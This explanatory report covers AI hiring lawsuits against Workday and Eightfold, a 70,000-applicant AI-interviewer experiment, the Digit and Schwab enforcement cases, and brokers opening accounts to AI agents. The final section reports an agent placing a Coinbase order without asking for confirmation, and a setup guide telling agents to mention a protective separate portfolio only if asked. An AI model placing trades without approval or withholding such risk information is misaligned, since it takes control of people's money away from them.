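This preliminary certification required little proof. Mobley had to make substantial allegations that the members were in a similar position, and the only consequence was that other applicants would receive notice of the suit. Workday wanted a stricter test because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. Lin refused, partly because a stricter test could let a company gain an advantage by holding back documents until after the ruling. She also rejected the argument that the group was too big to notify, writing, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

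In July 2025 Judge Lin ruled that the collective also covered features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday had objected, but Lin held that she should wait to consider any material differences between the scoring algorithms until the company tried to break up the collective, PPC Land reports. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

On March 6, the day before that deadline, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Workday had argued that Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover applicants showed that it did not cover them. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, according to HR Dive. She also dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. In *What the Court Actually did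 in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing tells fellow employment lawyers that the order changed little and that they should "carry on".

The age ruling could still be overturned on appeal. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that applicants cannot bring such claims. Their decisions do not bind a court in California, but a higher court could agree with them. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July 2026 that Lin had refused Workday's request to appeal immediately. If Workday wins this point later, the claim that 15,000 people joined could fail without anyone deciding whether the software treats older people worse.

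### The remaining claims and the class action

In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add three named applicants, claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. Workday argued that the California claims had too little connection to the state. On June 22, 2026, Lin let them stand because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters.

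The ruling may allow people who live and apply for jobs in other states to use California law against a vendor based in California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had also argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this, citing a 2023 decision in which California's highest court held agents directly liable for their own conduct. An applicant would therefore not first have to prove that a particular employer broke the law.

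Lin also kept Jill Hughes's disability claim, which alleges that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and screen people out for it. She dismissed both FaithLinh Rowe's claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added both without permission, so the dismissals don't show whether either was true.

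On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would normally cover everyone who fits the definition without requiring them to sign up. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective as well. It said that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 members there was "no evidence" that its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It also said that the three disputed features were products of two companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself.

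Workday says the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features were causing the rejections, one might expect a difference. But people who join a suit about failed job applications will mostly report failures, whichever employers they applied to. A fair comparison would include applicants who succeeded.

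Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, and few people would do that over a job they did not get.

### What the 1.1 billion figure counts

Accounts of the case often cite 1.1 billion rejected applications. AI Standard of Care, a website that tracks the case, attributes the figure to a Workday filing and describes it as the number of applications "rejected through Workday's system". Workday argued in 2025 that the age collective might contain hundreds of millions of people, so a large figure supported its position at the time.

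The figure of 1.1 billion probably counts every unsuccessful application on the platform, whether a person or a machine rejected it. If 356 million applications led to 27 million offers in 2024, about 329 million led to none that year, so a total of 1.1 billion over the four and a half years before the 2025 order is unsurprising.

The figure is certainly not a count of people, since Mobley alone accounts for more than 100 applications. It is not a count of AI decisions either, because customers can leave the AI features off. Workday's filings of November 2026 include no count of applicants rejected by its AI.

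### Why a rejected applicant can seldom show what happened

An applicant usually gets a short email or nothing. She does not know whether the employer switched on an AI feature, what label it gave her, or whether a recruiter opened her CV. Mobley's lawyers have struggled to learn much of this, even though a court can order the release of evidence.

The applicant records belong to Workday's customers, who keep them in separate, password-protected accounts. Strydom explains that Lin refused to order Workday to hand them over because the company is not free to access them. The plaintiffs would have to request the records from the employers, and more than 11,500 organizations use Workday.

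Workday has also tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. Law360 reported in June 2026 that a judge had ruled the data protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between clients and their lawyers confidential. Privilege encourages companies to seek honest legal advice, but here it may also prevent the applicants from ever seeing some of the most relevant evidence, whether it would help them or clear Workday.

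The data the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages, according to Workday, so their expert did not analyze age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Graduation year could substitute for age. In an earlier age discrimination case against Google, the court told the two sides to discuss using it to identify applicants. But it would misclassify people who went to college late, and many older applicants leave the year off their CVs.

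The plaintiffs' lawyers may have caused some of the difficulty themselves. Law360 reported that a judge said in January 2026 that evidence indicated the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

Even an applicant who obtained her score could prove little with it. Privacy International found in tests that the same product can give identical CVs quite different scores, so one low score may be bad luck. Evidence of disparate impact comes from comparing large numbers of applicants, and only employers and vendors have the records needed to do that.

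### The suit against Eightfold

Another lawsuit would not require this comparison. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, which also sells AI hiring software, over secrecy rather than bias. In Kistler v. Eightfold AI, they argue that candidate scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that governs credit files and background checks. On October 1, 2026, Mills still described the case as an undecided test of that theory.

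Under the act, an employer must tell an applicant that it plans to obtain a consumer report on her and get her written permission. It must give her a copy before rejecting her because of the report. If she disputes a mistake, the company that compiled the report must investigate. If the theory succeeds, applicants could see their scores while they might still change the outcome, and they could enforce these rights without data on anyone else.

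The act covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A credit bureau that collects records of someone's debts from many lenders is a clear example. The case for covering a hiring software vendor is stronger if it adds information from other sources than if its software only compares the applicant's CV with the employer's job posting.

The right to dispute a report is easier to use against factual errors than against scores. An applicant can show that the software recorded the wrong job title or missed a degree. But if every fact is correct and she thinks she deserved an 8 instead of a 6, it is unclear what she would have to prove.

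## AI interviewers: the experiment with 70,000 applicants

An applicant who gets past the CV screen may next talk to an AI interviewer, software that conducts a job interview by phone or video. Their use began growing quickly in 2024, according to The Star's *Welcome to your job interview. Your interviewer is AI* (2025), partly because applicants were using AI to send far more applications than recruiters could handle. The best evidence comes from an experiment with real vacancies in the Philippines. People still made the hiring decisions, so the experiment tested only how well the software asks questions.

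### How a voice interviewer works

The interviewer in the experiment, called Anna, uses three programs in turn (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*). The first converts the applicant's speech into text, the second, a language model, writes the next question, and the third speaks it. A reply takes between 0.4 and 1.8 seconds.

The employer supplies a guide with up to 14 topics, such as the applicant's commute, education, past jobs, expected pay and reasons for applying. At every turn, the software adds the job description to the model's prompt, and the model either moves on to the next question or asks a follow-up. If an applicant says she left her last call center after two months, it may ask why. Separate rules block anything off-topic, so Anna has some choice in how it asks questions but little choice of topic.

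Each call opens with a statement that Anna is an AI and that a human recruiter will review the recording and make the decision. The median call lasts just under ten minutes. The applicant then takes a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviews the transcript, the recording and the test results, scores the interview from 1 to 3, and decides whether to offer a job.

Other employers also leave the scoring to software. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is common with recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions online without an interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel's results do not cover scores given by software, which may be as unstable as CV scores.

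### Who interviewed and who decided

Brian Jabarian, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance. PSG hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The jobs are entry-level and pay about $280 to $435 a month.

From March 7 to June 7, 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications. It found 67,056 applicants eligible for an interview and randomly assigned 40,103 to Anna, 13,557 to human recruiters, and 13,396 to a group whose members could choose their interviewer.

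A human recruiter made the hiring decision in all three groups. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted. The firm assigned Anna's interviews to recruiters by rotation, and those recruiters knew an AI had asked the questions.

The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid position as PSG's chief AI economist, which is a good reason for other researchers to replicate the experiment.

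### Offers, starts and retention

The AI interviews led to more job offers, and more of the applicants started work. In a survey of PSG's recruiters, only 15% had expected more offers, and 61% had expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Extra per 1,000 applications (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 10 (5 to 16) |
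| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 10 (5 to 14) |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 8 (4 to 12) |

In relative terms, job offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. These figures include everyone assigned to Anna, even people who refused to talk to an AI or whose call crashed.

The intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors, are somewhat too narrow because 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications and each has their own habits. When Jabarian and Henkel allowed for this, the effects remained statistically significant, but the interval for retention widened to between 2 and 14 extra people per 1,000.

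The AI interviews led to more people starting work, but those people were no more likely to stay for a month. By the paper's counts, 82% of those who started in each group were still there after a month. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that among people who accepted an offer and started the job, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for a month, but that figure is for everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

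A month is also a short time in an industry where, by some estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. That evidence is more limited because only some of the hires had performance records, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software.

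### Better information or easier judges

Jabarian and Henkel's main explanation is that Anna collected better information. In the transcripts, its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. Half of Anna's interviews covered at least ten topics, twice the share of human interviews that did. Anna's interviews also had more back-and-forth between interviewer and applicant, which was associated with a higher chance of an offer in the human interviews too. In the 2026 version, the researchers attribute the advantage to consistency. Many recruiters conduct the same interview in different ways, which adds noise to the results. An AI reduces that noise by following the guide while still responding to each applicant.

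This is plausible, but the human recruiters also ended about 25% of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, compared with about 7% for Anna. Part of the gain may come from Anna letting more borderline applicants finish the interview and take the test.

Recruiters may also have judged Anna's interviews more generously. They gave Anna's interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for interviews conducted by recruiters. Anna's interviews received fewer 1s and more 2s, but no more 3s. Of the recruiters who reviewed enough interviews of both kinds to compare, 69% made offers at a higher rate after AI interviews.

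The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because it changed two things at once. In the AI group, the AI asked the questions, and the recruiter judged a conversation she had not taken part in. A recruiter might judge an applicant more generously after reading a transcript than after an irritating phone call with them. To test for this, the firm would have needed another group in which recruiters judged interviews conducted by their colleagues.

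The people hired after AI interviews were at least as likely to start the job and to stay, whereas they would probably have been weaker if recruiters had only been more generous. However, recruiters gave the interview score less weight when Anna had asked the questions. The score's link to job offers was 30% to 50% weaker, depending on the statistical controls, and recruiters relied more on the English test. If Anna's interviews had given them much better information, one might expect them to give the score more weight, though they may just have been wary of an unfamiliar source.

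Anna made no recommendations, so none of these explanations depends on the AI judging candidates better, and the experiment doesn't show whether recruiters defer to a machine's advice.

The results are strong evidence that software can conduct a short, structured interview for a call-center job at least as well as this firm's recruiters. The vacancies came from 43 client accounts, but a single recruitment firm ran the process, in one country and for one type of work. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. The experiment did not test interviews for jobs such as warehouse manager, where an employer may want to hear how the applicant handled a theft or a strike.

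### What the applicants chose and reported

Of the applicants who chose between interviewers, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied online and 69% among those who walked into a recruitment center.

Convenience probably explains much of this. The online booking page offered an AI call at any time, while a human interview depended on the recruiter's availability. Applicants who didn't choose in time got a call from Anna, which explained how it worked before asking for their choice. Many applicants may have chosen the AI mainly to get the earliest slot.

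Applicants who chose the AI interviewer did slightly worse on the tests than those who chose a human. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in English and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.8. An employer that offers only AI interviews could therefore put off some stronger candidates, although the gap is small.

Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair and equally stressful. They found the AI less natural but were just as willing to recommend the firm.

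The survey also asked applicants whether the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender identity. About 3.3% said yes after an AI interview and 6.0% after a human one. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. But only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and just 22 applicants said yes after a human interview. The question measured how applicants felt, not whether the firm treated them equally, and it did not cover race, age, accent or disability.

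### Applicants who refuse or stay away

About 5% of Anna's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. News reports from late 2026 suggest wider resistance. Cawley (2026) reports in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* that people with jobs are avoiding companies that use AI interviews. Hale (2026) describes a similar backlash against companies that insist on them in *'It would make me think twice about applying'*.

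Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 2,832 job seekers and found that they would accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). This is weak evidence because it comes from a vendor and records what people say they would do. A YouGov poll with no such sponsor found that 64% of Britons rejected a different practice, the use of AI to filter job applications, according to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*.

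The surveys and the experiment do not necessarily conflict. PSG sent the same invitation to applicants assigned to Anna and to those assigned to a human, so the invitation gave them no reason to stay away. The experiment measured how people reacted after they had applied, so it could not count people who never apply to an employer known for AI interviews. People who already have a job can also wait for a different employer, a choice that someone looking for a first job at a call center may not have.

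Human review seems to matter to applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which people thought better of an organization if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. The studies did not show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fairer. An employer could therefore improve its reputation by advertising a review that rarely changes the AI's decisions.

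### Accent, disability and coached answers

PSG's supplier built Anna's speech recognition to handle Filipino-accented English. Jabarian and Henkel did not compare results by accent or test how the system treats people with disabilities. Applicants whose speech the software often gets wrong could do worse with it, despite the average gain. One applicant wrote in the survey that at times "the AI doesn't fully understand me". A person who stammers could have a worse problem if the software treats a pause as the end of an answer.

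A recruiter can catch such errors by listening to the recording. But Chicago Booth Review reports that recruiters make most final decisions from AI-generated transcripts, where a misheard answer may look like a bad one.

AI interviews are also vulnerable to coached answers. Jabarian and Henkel list applicants reading from a script or repeating buzzwords among the risks. Covering the same topics in every interview is fairer to applicants, but it also makes the interview easier to rehearse, especially with a chatbot. It is mildly reassuring that the hires in the experiment stayed as long as anyone else, but a month is too short to tell whether someone exaggerated her experience.

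One possible safeguard is for the software to refer the decision to a person whenever an interview provides too little evidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) examines this idea by looking at whether there is enough evidence for a decision and whether the decision is stable. Its benchmark uses synthetic interviews, and AI helped produce the reference judgments, so we can learn little from it about how real applicants bluff.

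### How far employers let the interviewer decide

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) surveyed 1,919 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and 75% reported that an AI had evaluated them before. That figure probably includes CV screening as well as interviews, and people who take online surveys are not typical applicants. According to Joveo's *AI Interviewing*, a recruitment vendor's summary of an industry report, adoption is "real, but largely experimental". Vendors' advertising mostly describes what their products can do, so it does not show how many employers have switched on automatic rejection.

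Salesforce, which supplies software to the staffing company Adecco, says that a recruiter there evaluates every candidate's answers and decides who goes on to the next round. Phenom, another vendor, advertises a more automated process. After its voice agent has screened a candidate, other agents let her book the next interview herself, according to HRTech Cube's *Phenom Delivers Most Advanced Conversational Voice Screening Agent for Hiring*. If a good enough answer leads straight to a booking, the software has advanced the candidate before a recruiter has approved it.

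Even at PSG, human control was stronger over offers than over rejections. Before any interview, a formula gave online applicants points for such things as a valid phone number, opened messages and a "yes" reply. The firm did not contact those who scored too low. Anna also ended some calls because the applicant failed a requirement. According to the paper, recruiters reviewed an application once the applicant had completed both the interview and the test, so some of these people may have been rejected before anyone looked at their application. That would be a gap in oversight, though a small one if the requirement was simple and the software had understood the answer.

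Employers also have a practical reason to cut back on human review, which can delay hiring. Among online applicants who got a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with Anna, the AI interviewer, and 2.6 days with a human interviewer, because recruiters took longer to get to interviews they had not conducted. The whole process took 22 days with Anna and 19 with a human interviewer, even though Anna reached applicants sooner.

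The savings were modest too. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview in the Philippines costs about $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest price, the AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews, and at the highest it never does. Where wages are high and a human interview costs $6.37, it pays for itself within 3,000 interviews at any of these prices. These estimates leave out the time recruiters spend reviewing AI interviews. An employer could save that time by letting the software reject the weakest candidates, but the experiment provides no evidence of how well it would identify them.

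## Savings apps and robo-advisers: automatic decisions under fixed rules

Savings apps and robo-advisers act without a person approving each decision, whereas in hiring a person usually makes the final decision, at least formally. A savings app predicts how much a customer can spare and moves that amount out of her checking account. A robo-adviser uses her answers to a questionnaire to choose a portfolio, then buys and sells to keep the investments in their set proportions. She agrees to this once, when she signs up, rather than before each transfer or trade.

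Savings apps and robo-advisers are much simpler than the language-model agents that some people now connect to their bank accounts. They follow rules that their designers fixed in advance, and they don't plan or choose tools. US regulators took action over two of them in 2022, for different reasons. Digit's software miscalculated what customers could afford, while Charles Schwab's worked as the firm had designed it.

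### How a savings app decides what to move

Digit, a savings app launched in February 2015, promised a way to "save money without thinking about it". Customers had to give it access to their checking accounts. Its software analyzed their transactions, decided when and how much to save, and transferred the money towards a goal such as a vacation or into a default "Rainy Day Fund". This description comes from the regulator's order, as quoted in *Algorithmic Action* (2022), a blog post by NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions.

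Digit kept its formula secret, but a simple version of such a forecast would work like this:

1. Read past transactions to find paydays, regular bills and everyday spending.
2. Predict what will leave the account before the next payday.
3. Subtract that amount and a safety margin from the balance.
4. Transfer what remains, up to any limit the customer has set.

Suppose a saver has $900 in her checking account on Monday and gets paid on Friday. The app predicts a $60 phone bill and $240 of groceries and fuel, which would leave $600. After subtracting a safety margin of $300, she can spare $300, but she has set a limit of $200. The app transfers $200, so the forecast low point is now $400.

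Her car insurance costs $450 and usually goes out on the 20th. This month the insurer collects it two weeks early, on Thursday. The balance falls to minus $50 and the bank charges her a $35 overdraft fee. Without the $200 transfer, she would have had $150 left. She can move the money back on Friday, but that doesn't cancel the fee.

A margin of $500 would have prevented the overdraft. The app would have moved only $100, and the balance would have fallen no lower than $50. But she would also save less every week, even when nothing unexpected happens.

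The safety margin a savings app leaves in an account won't cover every unexpected expense or late paycheck, and small error rates add up. If an app moves money twice a week and one transfer in a thousand causes an overdraft, about one customer in ten would be overdrawn over a year.

### Digit's no-overdraft guarantee

The savings app Digit told customers that it "never transfers more than you can afford" and promised to pay the bank's fee if a transfer overdrew an account. In August 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that both statements were deceptive. The transfers routinely caused overdrafts, which customers complained about daily. Digit had received nearly 70,000 refund requests since 2017.

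Since some overdrafts were unavoidable, the refund was the customer's real protection. It could also have given Digit a reason to forecast cautiously, because a $35 fee equaled seven months of its $5 subscription. But according to NAFCU, Digit's internal policy was to refund no more than two overdrafts per customer. It also refused refunds to people who had canceled their subscription or disconnected their checking account because of an overdraft, though that was the most natural way to keep the app out of their account.

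Digit also misled customers about interest. It held their savings in pooled accounts in its own name, and at first it paid them a fixed bonus and kept any interest above that. When it switched to a monthly subscription in April 2017, it told them it would no longer make money from their interest. The CFPB found that Digit continued to keep a significant amount of the interest.

The order required Digit to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers whose refunds it had refused, according to the CFPB's summary, *Hello Digit, LLC*. At $35 a fee, the minimum redress would cover just under 2,000 overdrafts, which is surprisingly few compared with the 70,000 refund requests. Digit had presumably paid many of those requests already, and in other cases its transfers may not have caused the overdraft. The penalty was about 40 times the minimum redress, so most of what Digit paid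 was punishment for misleading people.

### How a robo-adviser builds and maintains a portfolio

A robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire about the client's goals, when she will need the money and how she feels about losses. An algorithm then matches her with a ready-made portfolio. The investment research company Morningstar (2025) compared 16 such services in the United States. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, for example, has portfolios for 12 risk profiles.

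People choose the investments in robo-advisers' portfolios. Staff at Charles Schwab start from more than 2,000 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of investments that trade like a single share. They drop those that are too small, too new, too expensive or poor at tracking their index, which leaves 51, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

One of Schwab's sample clients is a 40-year-old father saving for his three-year-old twins to go to college. His portfolio is 58% stocks, 31.5% bonds and other fixed income, and 10.5% cash. If he invests $10,000 and stocks then rise by 25% while everything else stays flat, he holds more in stocks than he signed up for. The software sells some and spreads the proceeds:

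| | Target | At the start | After stocks rise 25% | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 58% | $5,800 | $7,250 | $6,641 |
| Fixed income | 31.5% | $3,150 | $3,150 | $3,607 |
| Cash | 10.5% | $1,050 | $1,050 | $1,202 |

Schwab's system checks each account daily but trades only when a holding leaves its target range. Vanguard rebalances when a holding drifts by more than 5 percentage points. Under that rule, a 20% rise in stocks would take the father's stock share to 62.4%, and the software would not trade. The 25% rise takes it to 63.3%, so the software sells $609 of stocks.

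Clients with at least $50,000 in a taxable account can also switch on tax-loss harvesting. If an ETF that cost $5,000 has fallen to $4,200, the software sells it, records an $800 loss to set against taxable gains, and buys a similar ETF. The replacement has to be a different ETF because US tax law disallows the loss if the investor buys the same security back within 30 days.

The questionnaire matters much more than any single rebalancing trade. Schwab's sample 30-year-old, who describes herself as aggressive, has 88% of her portfolio in stocks. If stocks fell by 30%, she would lose $2,640 on her stocks for every $10,000 in her portfolio, and the father would lose $1,740 on his. Morningstar criticizes E-Trade's questionnaire for leaving out how much risk clients can take given their wealth and how soon they need the money. Betterment's questionnaire emphasizes this. The same person could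 therefore get quite different portfolios from the two firms, much as one CV can get different scores from different hiring software.

### Schwab and the cash share

The father can't decline the 10.5% in cash, because the program requires it. Schwab launched the service in March 2015, advertising no advisory fees and no hidden fees, and earned money from the cash instead. It moved clients' cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients.

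Suppose a client has $50,000 with Schwab, including $5,000 in cash, and the bank pays her 1% on the cash and lends it at 4%. The bank earns $150 a year on the difference. That is more than the $125 she would pay a robo-adviser charging 0.25%, the median fee in Morningstar's report, but it doesn't appear as a charge on her statement.

Holding $5,000 in cash instead of investing it costs her $300 in a year when her other investments return 7%, and saves her $550 in a year when they lose 10%. Schwab still defends cash as a source of stability, which is reasonable for a cautious investor.

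In *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, objected to what Schwab had told clients about the cash. Until November 2018, Schwab's disclosures attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the amount "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

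Three Schwab subsidiaries settled with the SEC in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, consisting of about $52 million in past gains and interest and a $135 million penalty, and to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and advertising. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for 186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022) reports that a federal judge in California had dismissed a class action six days before the SEC announced the settlement. The clients in that case had accused Schwab of putting too much of their money in cash.

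A reviewer of the trades in these accounts would probably have found nothing wrong, because the software correctly compared each portfolio with its target and restored the balance. But people at Schwab had set the targets partly to serve the firm's interest, so every correct trade served that interest, even when the client had asked for the best return at a given risk.

A default setting can have a similar effect even when the firm discloses it. Ally Invest, another robo-adviser in Morningstar's report, puts new clients in a portfolio that has no advisory fee but holds 30% in cash. They can switch to one that holds 2% in cash and charges 0.30% a year. Because the free version keeps an extra 28% of the portfolio in cash, it is the better deal only if investments beat cash by less than about 1.1 percentage points a year. Most people invest because they expect to beat cash by more than that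 over the long term.

### What savers gain from automation

A robo-adviser's clearest benefit is its low price. A traditional adviser charges about 1% a year, according to Morningstar, while the median robo-adviser fee is 0.25%. If $50,000 grows by 6% a year before fees, after 20 years it becomes about $153,000 with the robo-adviser and $133,000 with the traditional adviser. But a human adviser may also help with insurance, taxes and an inheritance. Automated services can also be expensive for small savers if they charge a flat fee. Acorns charges at least $36 a year, which is 2.5% of its estimated average account of $1,425.

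Rebalancing may also prevent some bad trades. The software follows the same rule in a crash, when a frightened investor might sell everything. She can still do something similar by retaking the questionnaire with more cautious answers. Charles Schwab advises clients whose goals are long-term or unchanged to "stay the course".

The available figures for savings apps come from Oportun, the lender that bought Digit in December 2021. Its automatic savings product, now called Set & Save, appears to be Digit under a new name, since the company dates its results from 2015, the year Digit launched. Oportun (2026) reports that members save an average of $1,800 a year. At that rate, saving $6,000 would take more than three years. If the subscription still costs the $5 a month that Digit charged in 2022, the fee equals 3.3% of the average member's annual savings.

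In July 2026 Oportun added Smart Bills, a feature that detects regular bills and sets money aside before they are due. It is meant to prevent the kind of problem in the car insurance example, but if the money is in a separate account, it still has to be moved back to checking before an early bill arrives. Members can set limits, pause saving or withdraw at any time. Oportun says that people who use Smart Bills save 48% more per month than those who use Set & Save alone.

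That comparison is weak evidence that the feature causes people to save more. Members chose whether to use it, and those who did may already have had higher incomes or better habits. Money set aside for rent is also spent when the rent is due, so setting aside more each month may not leave members with more savings at the end of the year.

The $1,800 average also doesn't show what members would have saved without the app or whether they borrowed more elsewhere. Someone who saves $1,800 while owing the same amount on a credit card at 20% pays $360 a year in interest that she could have avoided by paying off the card. A convincing test would be to offer the app to a random half of a group of applicants and compare the two halves' savings minus debts a year later.

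### The firms and their regulators since 2022

Both services still operate. Oportun's members had saved a total of $13.5 billion by the end of September 2026, according to the company's *Investor Relations* page, though its figures don't show how much of that they have since withdrawn.

Schwab still requires clients to hold cash and still earns income from it, but it now ties the interest rate to the yield on one of its money market funds. In June 2026 that was 3.21%, according to the company's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*. Clients' main cost is now the return they miss by holding cash instead of investing it. After the settlement, Schwab told prospective clients that it earns income from the cash and that the cash lowers performance when riskier assets do better. Morningstar put the cash share at 6% to 30%, depending on the portfolio, and called it excessive, but rated the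 service above average overall. Schwab told NerdWallet that the average client holds between 6% and 10% in cash (*Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review 2026*).

Robo-advisers have not replaced human advisers, although some people predicted in the early 2010s that they would. Morningstar cites estimates that robo-advisers managed between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024, or about 2% of the US retail market. J.P. Morgan closed its service in 2023 because of weak demand, and Goldman Sachs sold its own to Betterment the next year. All but one of the services Morningstar reviewed now offer contact with a human adviser. Large firms such as Vanguard, Fidelity and Schwab now dominate, and many use their automated services to attract young investors who may later pay for a human adviser.

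The CFPB has largely withdrawn from this kind of work. In September 2025 it ended an order against the lender Enova and waived any alleged violations of that order. It had fined Enova $15 million for, among other things, withdrawing customers' money without consent. It later released the credit bureau TransUnion from a five-year order nearly three years early. American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion* reports that the agency was bringing no enforcement actions and was not overseeing nonbanks, while trying to dismiss up to 90% of its staff.

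The Digit order seems to still be in effect, since the CFPB docket listed no termination as of August 2026. But Digit was a nonbank, and the CFPB would now be much less likely to act against another nonbank that broke the same promises about its app.

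## AI agents with access to bank and brokerage accounts

In 2026 several brokers began letting customers connect a general-purpose AI agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to an account and have it place orders. Unlike robo-advisers, these agents interpret an instruction and choose the steps themselves. The brokers hold customers responsible for whatever their agents do, even when a short instruction doesn't fully capture what the customer wants. In October, however, some of the largest US banks began blocking agents from customers' accounts.

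### What four brokers allow

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI model call another company's tools. Once the customer signs in with her broker and approves the connection, the agent can check a balance or submit an order through a tool call.

Robinhood, a US broker, opened to AI agents on May 27. The customer creates a separate account for the agent and puts money into it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. At launch, the agent could trade only shares, so it could lose no more than the customer had put in (Robinhood, 2026).

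Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals that are on by default, but the overview warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's staff can look up what the customer asked for and what the agent did. But the company accepts no responsibility for losses and does not supervise or audit outside agents.

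Agents can also shop with a virtual card, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*. The customer either approves each purchase or sets a monthly limit, and is solely responsible for purchases the agent makes on her instructions.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that now also offers US shares, followed in June. At launch, it compared the service to giving the agent a gift card, though customers could not yet set exact limits. They can now cap the size of a single order and the total over any 24 hours. Coinbase enforces these caps on its own servers, so the agent cannot change them. However, there is no default cap, and the caps do not apply when the agent closes a position or moves money between the customer's portfolios.

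The agent cannot withdraw money from Coinbase, except to pay approved data providers up to about $5 at a time. A customer might tell it to spend no more than $20 on research, but the servers do not enforce that budget.

ChatGPT can place Coinbase orders with or without the customer's approval, depending on how the customer connected it. The official plugin shows a confirmation card before each order, but a custom connection to Coinbase's standard server has no such step. When Coinbase tested that server, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. Weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product.

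Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it only with what they are willing to risk. But in its setup guide for agents, Coinbase instructs them to explain this option only if the user asks. A customer who lets her agent handle the setup will see a list of portfolios on the approval screen, but she may not learn why Coinbase recommends a separate one.

Scalable Capital, a Munich bank and broker with more than a million customers, opened its platform to AI agents on August 25 (Scalable Capital, 2026). According to the company's *Agentic Investing*, customers approve trades and savings plans in its own app before they take effect. This step is harder to bypass than a request for approval in the chat, because the agent does not control the app. Agents cannot make deposits or withdrawals. The company does not monitor the agent, and the customer bears the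 investment risk.

At a fourth broker, Interactive Brokers, the agent prepares orders by default and the customer submits each one, according to the company's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. Only after at least ten such trades over two weeks can the customer let the agent trade without approval, in a separate partition that the customer has funded with cash. The agent can't borrow or sell short there, but it can make some options trades. The customer remains responsible for every order.

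Ten trades are too few to show that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets one order in 50 wrong has an 82% chance of making no mistakes in its first ten. The trades a user approved may also have been simple ones, such as buying a named share, while the agent's later work may involve choosing the shares.

Interactive Brokers also warns customers about agents that use a web browser. An agent that logs in to the ordinary website has full control of the account, and none of the partition's limits apply.

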